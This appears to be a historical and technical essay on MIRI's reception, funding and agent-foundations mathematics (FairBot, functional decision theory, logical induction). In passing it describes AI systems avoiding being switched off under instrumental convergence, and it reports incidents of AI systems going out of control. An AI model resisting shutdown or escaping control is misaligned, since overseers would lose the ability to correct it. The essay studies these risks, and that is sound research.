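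Jobs in the field are also less independent of the institute than they look. In 2012 Muehlhauser was planning a paper with Christiano, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Four years later Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's investigation of a grant to MIRI, Christiano was one of its technical advisers, and Muehlhauser worked there too. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for papers mainly by newer staff, partly to avoid judging work to which Christiano had contributed. When people hire from their own circle, a good job shows that the person's friends think well of them. The jobs at AI companies and in the Commerce Department count for more, since those employers had many other candidates. Even those jobs are not fully independent, because Amodei had been debating the institute's ideas with Karnofsky since 2011.

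### The lack of machine-learning experience

By 2016 Open Philanthropy had the narrower worry that MIRI's staff had little contact with academia and very little practical experience with machine learning, the method of building AI by training programs on data. It named one exception, Jessica Taylor, a recent hire. Its intuition was that safety research works best when it stays close to the most advanced machine learning.

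This objection was about a missing skill, not degrees. Christopher Olah, one of the four technical advisers on the grant, had no university degree but had done respected research on neural networks, the layered programs behind most recent AI. The objection was easier to test than Karnofsky's general complaint because it named the skill and explained why MIRI would need it.

A test came soon after, in May 2016, when MIRI announced a second line of research, on making AI systems like those of the time safe. Open Philanthropy thought this might produce better results than the older mathematics, but was not confident that MIRI had any special advantage in it. Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the main people behind the new programme, left in 2017. In its review of 2018, MIRI no longer treated the programme as separate. It described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization",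 along with related software, and reported that progress had been steady but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. At the end of 2020, MIRI stopped focusing mainly on these projects.

MIRI did contribute to one influential machine learning paper in this period, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It is about what happens when training produces a program that pursues its own goals. Only one of its five authors, Garrabrant, was on MIRI's research staff. Hubinger was an intern, and the other three were outside collaborators.

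MIRI's attempt to work on current systems faltered even though it had far more formal training in 2017 than in 2012. Its lack of machine-learning experience predicted that outcome much better than a count of degrees did, although it may not have been the cause. MIRI's leaders thought that ordinary machine learning produced systems too opaque to be made safe, so they looked for another approach. A group with that view will have trouble attracting and keeping machine-learning researchers, so the view may explain both the missing experience and the abandoned programme. The problems were also hard enough that people with any background could have failed to solve them.

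Karnofsky could hardly have identified this gap in machine learning in May 2012, because the result that convinced most researchers of the power of large neural networks, a decisive win in an image-recognition contest, came that autumn. But a donor who followed his advice and kept asking what the staff had achieved in relevant areas would have asked about machine learning within a few years, while a donor who asked only about doctorates would have been satisfied by 2016.

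## Missing endorsements and academic interest after Superintelligence

Donors who could not judge the institute's staff themselves could ask whether AI experts agreed with the staff. By 2012 very few experts had publicly said they did, and Karnofsky counted this against the institute.

Karnofsky suspected both that the institute had argued its case badly and that experts had good reasons for dismissing it that they had never written down. He was largely right about the first, but when he later looked for the experts' reasons, he did not find them.

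### Who supported the institute in 2012

Karnofsky first raised the complaint with the staff in February 2011. According to notes from GiveWell, he told them that famous people mostly ignored their arguments, and that the people he knew who seemed best placed to judge disagreed with the institute for much the same reasons he did. The staff responded by citing Thiel, who had given $250,000 over the past year, and Tallinn, who had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas without finding one.

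Karnofsky hadn't known this, and he thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. But Tallinn was a software entrepreneur, not an AI researcher. By May 2012, people were pointing Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil. He had watched both men speak at Singularity Summits and thought they probably disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI will be a catastrophe by default. Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought both men might back the institute because they liked the Summit, or ambitious technology in general.

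In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (July 2012), Muehlhauser called the complaint "generally true", despite three celebrity endorsements on the institute's new donation page. He wrote that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He was more impressed that the latest edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading AI textbook, gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI. The textbook discussed the work of Yudkowsky and of Steve Omohundro, another writer on the subject, but left out machine ethics, an older and far larger academic field.

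The few pages in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook show that they knew the institute's arguments and thought students should hear of them, though this was not an endorsement. The institute might have won their endorsement in 2012 if it had asked, since both signed an open letter on AI safety two and a half years later.

Muehlhauser's reply also contains some evidence against the idea that experts shared a strong objection. Karnofsky's best guess was that the experts had something like tool AI in mind. Muehlhauser quoted Yudkowsky's answer that other people who had thought about the danger each had a different "obvious" solution. For example, Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that value a particular kind of complexity in what they perceive. If experts had all known of a decisive objection, they would probably have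 agreed more closely on what it was.

### Bostrom's book and where its ideas came from

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that machines might pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that the result could be a very powerful agent with goals that conflict with ours. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) retells Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that runs a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. It understands what people want, but does harm because it pursues the goal its makers actually gave it.

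Readers of Less Wrong had known such stories for years. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, compared Bostrom's book with Yudkowsky's writings and concluded that Yudkowsky had stated all its big ideas earlier. He credited Bostrom with many of the details, and with bringing the rigour of a good analytic philosopher to ideas that others had put "more informally or erratically". Goertzel had little reason to flatter Yudkowsky, since he thought both men exaggerated the danger, and Muehlhauser's reply lists him among the people who had called the pursuit of Friendly AI silly.

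But stating an idea earlier does not make someone its source. In December 1998, on a futurist mailing list called Extropians, Yudkowsky argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent machine choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a machine can be highly intelligent and have no motive to act morally, an early version of what he later named the orthogonality thesis, one of the main premises of his book. Yudkowsky's institute took about five more years to reorganise itself around the same idea. Yudkowsky's influence is clearer in the chapter on how fast an AI might improve itself, which uses terms and arguments from his public debate with Hanson. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been arguing for more than fifteen years, and the book owes a lot to the institute but is not a copy of its work.

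Karnofsky skimmed the book before publication. As he recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and Russell publicly agreed that getting a machine's values right was a problem. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates raised the alarm about AI around this time. Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, wrote that when the book appeared, long-term questions about smarter-than-human AI "were simply not a part of mainstream discussions".

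Superintelligence made nearly the same case better and won over people the institute had failed to reach, so poor argument must have been part of the problem in 2012, though probably not all of it. Bostrom also had a position at Oxford, and by 2014 machine learning was improving fast enough to make the subject seem less remote. A few years earlier, Bostrom had said that it is much easier to get academics to pay attention from inside a university, while a body like the institute can more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds. Muehlhauser quoted the remark in his reply to Karnofsky.

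### The Puerto Rico conference and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the charity's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended and Tallinn paid for the whole event. The charity's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers excluded journalists and forbade participants to repeat one another's remarks without permission, so that AI researchers from universities and companies could speak freely.

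An open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reports more than 70 first signatories. They included Russell, Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser signed alongside them. The letter eventually received about 8,600 signatures.

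These were the kinds of people whose endorsement Karnofsky had found missing in 2012, but the letter they signed was much milder than the institute's claims. The letter called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Loss of control over advanced machines was one of many topics in an attached research list, along with self-driving cars, privacy and jobs. GiveWell was unsure how many signatories thought they were supporting research on loss of control. It argued that there was reason for concern either way, because if they had not meant to support it, people well placed to examine the danger were failing to do so. That may be a good argument for funding work on the subject, but the signatures are still too ambiguous to count as endorsements.

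Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, about ten times the yearly budget of either MIRI or Bostrom's institute. The first round of grants was to distribute $6 million, and nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million. Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the round as the first explicitly aimed at funding mainstream academic work on AI safety.

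MIRI had two of the 37 winning teams. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) puts MIRI's share at $299,310. Most of that was for three years of workshops and research on its own mathematical problems, and the rest was for AI Impacts, a project that used historical and other data to study the likely course of AI. Several other winners had worked with MIRI or were about to. The table lists them along with the two largest grants, which went to Bostrom and Russell.

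| Lead applicant | Subject | Amount | Connection with the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Centre for research on AI strategy | $1,500,000 | Long-standing collaborator |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 | None on staff |
| Benya Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 | Staff |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring human values | $227,212 | Joint work with Jessica Taylor of MIRI |
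| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning skills for AI researchers | $111,757 | Former staff; the centre began at the institute |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | Summer programme in rationality | $88,050 | Early support from MIRI for the programme |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Human oversight of AI | $50,000 | Collaborator |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts | $49,310 | Staff |
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Checking proofs about self-reference | $36,750 | Joint work with Fallenstein |
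| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching AI human values | $20,000 | Former staff |

The amounts on the Future of Life Institute's list total $6.7 million. MIRI's own grants make up about 4 per cent of that, and everyone in the table except Bostrom and Russell received about an eighth between them. Fallenstein's grant tied for fourth among the 32 research projects, a respectable result for a group that had almost no technical programme three years earlier. It added little to MIRI's income, since a third of the $250,000 is about 5 per cent of what MIRI spent in 2015.

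The competition was also less independent of the institute than a government research council would have been. Dewey, the institute's former research associate, helped run it, and MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed these ties and judged that the reviewers had favoured neither the existing safety groups nor mainstream academics. It also reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were small for the effort involved. GiveWell thought this might explain why few winners worked on deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

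### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in September 2016 that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on the dangers of AI. His longer account, in which he recalls skimming Bostrom's book, explains how much the missing endorsements had influenced him. When he met the institute's ideas in 2007, he could follow the basic logic but felt unqualified to judge them. He assumed that every important topic has a community of real experts. Those experts were not backing the institute, so he supposed they knew of strong counterarguments. From about 2011 he thought tool AI was probably the main counterargument, since friends in technical jobs tended to find it intuitive.

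He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or reluctant to discuss them because they feared looking unserious. They did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. The reception of *Superintelligence* affected him most. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which could not be the case if those colleagues had considered and rejected them years before. None of the researchers whose criticisms he saw used his argument about tools and agents.

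Reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong, though he did not read the open letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought more about these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. By 2016 he believed that the institute's staff were about as close to experts as the subject had, whereas in 2012 he had been waiting for experts to approve of the institute.

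There are reasons to be careful with this account. A conference on the risks of AI, funded by a man who already believed in them, will not attract many researchers who think the subject is nonsense. People who dismiss the subject also seldom write careful rebuttals, so a shortage of good rebuttals is weak evidence that none could be written. Karnofsky had also grown closer to the movement around the institute, and he says this made him more willing to trust its arguments.

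By August 2015, though, Karnofsky's colleagues had looked beyond their friends. They had asked senior computer scientists for serious arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for, and had read an online debate about Bostrom's book on Edge.org. GiveWell found the arguments in that debate largely unconvincing. Many of the critics were attacking the idea of conscious machines with hostile feelings, while Bostrom was worried about machines that faithfully carry out a badly chosen goal. Karnofsky had also publicly committed to the opposite view, and the book's reception was not what he would have predicted. His assumption about the experts was mistaken, and he deserves credit for checking it.

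He could have checked it sooner. From 2013 onwards, he asked AI researchers whether they had reasons for their lack of concern or had simply never looked into it. That question would have made just as much sense in 2011. Tallinn had already asked around about something similar and got the same answer.

### From robustness to extinction

Universities set up new research centers soon after the 2015 grants. In 2016 Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with money from Open Philanthropy, and Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, but by then many other places were doing similar work.

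In May 2023, eminent researchers endorsed the institute's central worry without the ambiguity of the 2015 letter. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their part in creating deep learning. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Yann LeCun, who had shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and went on calling such fears misguided.

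Signatures show only the views of people willing to sign, so surveys are a useful check. The largest came from AI Impacts, the project for which MIRI had won $49,310 in 2015. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, and the estimates are guesses about something nobody knows how to measure. But researchers would not give such answers if their field had privately refuted the institute's case.

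In 2025 Severin Field published a smaller survey, of 111 AI experts, called *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* It found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. That idea, which Omohundro and Bostrom did most to develop, is basic to the institute's case, so most of these experts shared the concern without knowing one of the main arguments for it. Field also found that the experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Something like Karnofsky's distinction therefore did have a following among experts, though the survey came thirteen years after he guessed that it explained their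 silence.

That October Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed another statement from the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and until the public supported it. This was close to MIRI's own position by then, since MIRI had largely given up technical research for public advocacy.

The month before, Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. According to MIRI (2025), it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Bengio, the geneticist George Church and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke recommended the book, as did a retired three-star general and several former White House security officials. The actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political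 strategist Steve Bannon also promoted it. Some reviewers called it essential reading, while others dismissed it.

Karnofsky had asked in 2012 for a leading expert to publicly endorse the institute's own statement of its case, and Bengio did so. But people recommend books they only partly agree with, and most of the others on the list know no more about AI than Thiel did. Producing and promoting the book also cost far more than it brought in. MIRI's fundraiser at the end of that year, its first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target.

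The most recent evidence is MIRI's report in autumn 2026 that chief executives of AI firms and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown of the industry. Alongside these calls, MIRI mentioned a resignation from Anthropic and a series of incidents in which AI systems had gone out of control. This is better evidence that the concern has spread than that MIRI was responsible, because people who have watched a system misbehave can start to worry without reading Yudkowsky's essays.

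### Interest in the problem and interest in the research

Hardly anyone in this history endorsed the institute's theory. The 2015 letter, the 2023 statement and the recommendations for the 2025 book all concern the danger of AI or what governments should do about it. Few of the 2015 grants supported the theory either. Apart from MIRI's own award, the only one for its kind of mathematics was $36,750 for Kumar, who was working with Fallenstein. Learning human values from behaviour was more popular, and Russell, Evans and Christiano all won grants for it. Goertzel observed that year that MIRI's young mathematicians were proving interesting theorems, but that none yet had any particular practical implications.

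Citations are a better test of the research than letters. Who cites a paper is more informative here than how many citations it has, because a few colleagues in a small field can raise one another's counts. Three papers with MIRI authors show a fairly consistent pattern.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, asks how to design an AI that will let people correct it or switch it off. Two well-known papers cited it the following year. Armstrong wrote one of them, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, so that citation was partly a self-citation. The other, *The Off-Switch Game*, came from Russell's group at Berkeley, which was independent of MIRI. It takes up MIRI's question and offers its own answer, a machine that is unsure what people want and therefore has a reason to let them intervene. The word "corrigibility"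 has since become standard among safety researchers.

*Logical Induction*, the 2016 paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, is the best-known product of MIRI's mathematics. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) develops some of that paper's ideas for agents that must make choices with limited computing power. One of its three authors, Abram Demski, had worked on the subject at MIRI. Another, Vincent Conitzer, is an established computer scientist who had not worked on it there, though he had won one of the 2015 grants. At least some academics outside MIRI therefore took up the mathematics itself, but they were theorists interested in the same puzzles.

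*Risks from Learned Optimization*, written mostly by people outside MIRI's research staff, had more influence on machine learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, appeared at one of the main machine learning conferences. It cited the earlier paper and produced a related failure in small video games, where trained programs kept their skills in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the MIRI-linked paper that experimenters found most useful, thus had the least to do with agent foundations. It contains concepts and definitions but no theorems.

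Other researchers, then, mostly took questions and some vocabulary from MIRI. That is a real contribution, since a field needs to know what its problems are, but the institute had hoped for more. The complaint about missing endorsements was true in 2012. Events between 2015 and 2023 made it outdated as a complaint about the problem MIRI worked on, but it has remained at least partly true of MIRI's theory.

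### How much of this the institute caused

The institute's influence is easiest to trace through Tallinn. In 2011 he was one of only two endorsers whom its staff thought worth naming to Karnofsky. By January 2015 he had helped found both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, and was paying for the conference that led to the open letter and Musk's donation. A donor in 2012 who discounted Tallinn because he was not an AI expert would have badly underestimated his importance.

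In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy also credited the institute's early writing with an important role in publicising and sharpening the alignment problem, while accepting that others had discussed the dangers of AI earlier. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some funding for this alone, whatever they thought of its technical papers.

In the same review, Open Philanthropy blamed MIRI for some of the neglect that MIRI complained of. It thought that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by staff. This fits what Karnofsky heard in San Francisco about researchers who were afraid of looking unserious, although Open Philanthropy gave no examples and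 the fear may have had other causes. Muehlhauser had admitted in 2012 that the subject reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, and that the institute had "some bad reputation" that a new organisation would not have.

Without the institute, Bostrom would probably still have written about the subject, since he held some of its central ideas by 1998, and the progress of deep learning would have alarmed people like Hinton sooner or later. But *Superintelligence* would have been thinner, and fewer people would have been ready to organise a conference, judge grant applications or apply for the money in 2015. The institute probably brought serious academic interest forward by several years, mainly through the people it persuaded, who then had to make the case in a form other researchers were willing to listen to.

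## What the agent-foundations papers showed

Karnofsky expected MIRI's theory to turn out to be irrelevant. Whether he was right depends largely on its theorems, and this section explains two of them step by step. One shows how two programs can cooperate by proving things about each other. The other gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved yet. Both come from agent foundations, MIRI's name for its mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should handle logic, decisions and reasoning about itself.

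### A reasoner inside the world it reasons about

Most mathematical models of a rational agent put the agent outside its environment, as a chess player sits outside the board. AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the purest example. It considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It needs unlimited computing power, and its model of the world cannot include the machine that runs it.

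A real AI system would be a physical object, far smaller than the world it had to model. People could copy or predict it, and it could damage or rewrite itself. MIRI later called the study of such reasoners "embedded agency".

Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's programme at the end of 2014 in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They divided it into designing agents that reliably pursue the goals people give them, making those agents tolerant of their designers' mistakes, and specifying the right goals. Most of the problems they thought researchers could already tackle fell into the first category. These included how an agent should model a world that contains it, make decisions, and handle uncertainty about logic, and how it could trust a successor cleverer than itself. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting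 papers, among them the one on corrigibility.

Nate Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI did this work to clear up confusion about ideas such as "alignment", so that whoever built advanced AI would see the problem clearly. MIRI did not expect it to produce a design for a safe machine. Soares cited Yudkowsky's analogy of people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. They could build bigger rockets, but they would not know where to point them. MIRI also argued in its agenda that when a failure could be fatal, engineers need a theory that explains why a design works, not just evidence that it seems to.

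Soares granted that people could probably build human-level AI without any of these concepts, since evolution produced human brains without any understanding. He thought this made the concepts more urgent, because evolution selected for spreading genes and still produced people who use birth control. But someone can accept all of that and still doubt that theorems about ideal reasoners will help anyone control a machine produced by trial and error.

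### Cooperation by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by defecting. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would each have gotten if both had cooperated.

Game theorists had already studied a version in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz later called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player can do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of the Howard–McAfee program form such a pair, but they cooperate only if their code matches exactly. Critch's *Parametric Bounded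 Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a harmless comment to one copy's code, which makes the other copy defect. Having both programs simulate each other doesn't help either, because each simulation contains another simulation and neither program ever finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), based on work done at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, used proof instead of simulation. Its simplest program, FairBot, looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only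 when the opponent does too.

It is harder to see what happens when one FairBot meets another. Each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's choice, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. Write S ⊢ φ for "S proves φ", and □φ for the statement, inside S, that a proof of φ exists. Löb's theorem is:

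If S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

Löb showed that if the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove this claim only about statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the claim seems like something a system ought to accept about every statement.

Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can prove each of the following:

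1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does. This follows directly from the code.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both statements have proofs, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately, and so both programs cooperate.
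5. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of φ.

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each FairBot finds a proof of the other's cooperation, and both cooperate.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other only because FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. A program with the opposite default would cooperate unless it could prove that its opponent would defect, and by the same reasoning, two copies of it would defect against each other.

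FairBot is much more robust than the programs of the 1980s. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs from different axioms.

Vladimir Slepnev had already proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft that Barasz and colleagues credit. They added a general theory of programs that act on proofs, and a better program called PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it would score more by defecting. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The extra test requires slightly stronger axioms, which include the assumption that Peano arithmetic is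 consistent. Barasz and colleagues also showed that no program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

The theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, but they don't show that it is practical. The paper's answer to whether sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate in a real prisoner's dilemma is "In a word, no, not yet," because the programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and their calculations might be impossibly long. Critch's paper brought the result a little closer to practice by proving a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. Later theorists have kept working on the game, for instance in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), and an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent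 Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation again.

Exchanging code would be only the first difficulty for real AI systems. Each side would also have to know that the code it had read was the code the other would actually run, and prove what that code would do. Such a proof is feasible for a ten-line program, but far harder for a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training.

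### Functional decision theory

The game between programs resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The open one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and the open box always adds $1,000. People who follow this advice usually leave with only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that you treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. The predictor has in effect worked out the same function, so if its output is "take one box", the closed box is full and you leave with $1 million.

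Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, also recommends taking one box. But it wrongly recommends against smoking in a case where a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for tobacco, and smoking itself does no harm. Philosophers had argued over these cases for decades, and Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory was a forerunner of the theory in the 2017 paper. The paper offered a single rule that does better than causal theory in Newcomb's problem, better than evidential theory in the smoking case, and better than both in some other cases.

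The rule has an important gap for machines. A program that always gives the same output for the same input has only one possible answer to a given problem. To compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if it gave a different answer, which is like working out what would follow if 7 were even. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the comparison yields nothing useful. A program that has not yet worked out its own answer might do better by treating each possibility as uncertain, but that requires probabilities for mathematical statements.

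### Prices for unproved mathematics

Standard probability theory handles uncertainty about facts you could learn by looking, such as how a coin has landed, but not about facts you could work out by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if the digit is a 7, a reasoner who obeys these laws must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. An AI system would face the same difficulty whenever it had to predict a program, including itself, that it had no time to run.

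The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and others had since proposed partial solutions. In 2012 Demski published a computable method whose probabilities become consistent if it runs for ever. That alone is not much use, because the hard part is assigning sensible probabilities to statements before they are proved. A method that gave every statement a probability of zero, and changed it to one when somebody found a proof, would eventually be right about every theorem.

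Garrabrant and colleagues started from an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used to justify ordinary probability theory. Under this argument, your beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could use them to take money from you without risk. This test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can always win. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore considered only bookmakers with limited computing power.

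The model of logical induction is a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Each day a slow theorem-prover publishes more theorems and the market sets new prices. A trader is a rule that uses the date and the price history to decide what to buy and sell. It is "efficiently computable" if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, adds that this particular limit is not crucial.

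A labelling of every statement as true or false is possible on a given day if the theorems published by then do not rule it out. For each possible labelling, we can calculate what a trader's deals so far would be worth if that labelling were correct. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all labellings possible on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so the trader risks a bounded loss for an unbounded gain. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

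### Far-off digits of pi

Suppose each day the market has to price a new claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7. Each digit is further out than the last, and all are so far out that the theorem-prover settles each claim only long after the day the market has to price it.

If the market price of new claims stays at 5 cents, a trader can buy one share, wait for the theorem-prover to settle it, then buy a share in that day's claim, and repeat. If one digit in ten is a 7, then 1,000 purchases cost $50 and pay about $100. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so its losses are bounded, while its profit grows without limit. If the price stays at 20 cents, another trader can sell one share at a time, waiting for each to settle, and take in $200 for every 1,000 sales while paying out about $100.

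A market that meets the criterion cannot leave either opportunity open forever, so the starting prices of successive new claims converge to 10 cents. Each claim's price then moves to $1 or zero once the theorem-prover has worked out the digit.

This result assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of these digits of pi in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. If such a rule existed, a trader could profit from it until the prices reflected it.

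By definition, a trader's orders must also change smoothly as prices change. This lets the market price statements about its own prices without paradox. One such statement amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents it is true and traders should buy, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Because they must change gradually, there is always a price at which they neither buy nor sell.

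### What Garrabrant and colleagues proved

Their main theorem is that, for any theorem-prover of this kind, an algorithm can compute prices that meet the criterion. The algorithm admits one more trader each day from a list of all the efficient traders. It gives each trader a budget and merges them all into one giant trader, in which those further down the list carry less weight. On day n it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that such prices exist. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1, the giant trader can never make more than $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

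"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner that assigns probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and its algorithm has 12 of them. The algorithm's designers aimed only to make it computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten properties follow. For example, if an efficient rule generates a series of theorems that are easy to state but very slow to prove, the algorithm, which uses market prices as probabilities, learns to price them near $1 long before the proofs arrive. Earlier work had already used markets to combine predictions, and Demski's method was already consistent in the long run. The paper added a single condition that makes a computable reasoner learn to predict theorems before it can prove them, for every pattern that an efficient trader could detect.

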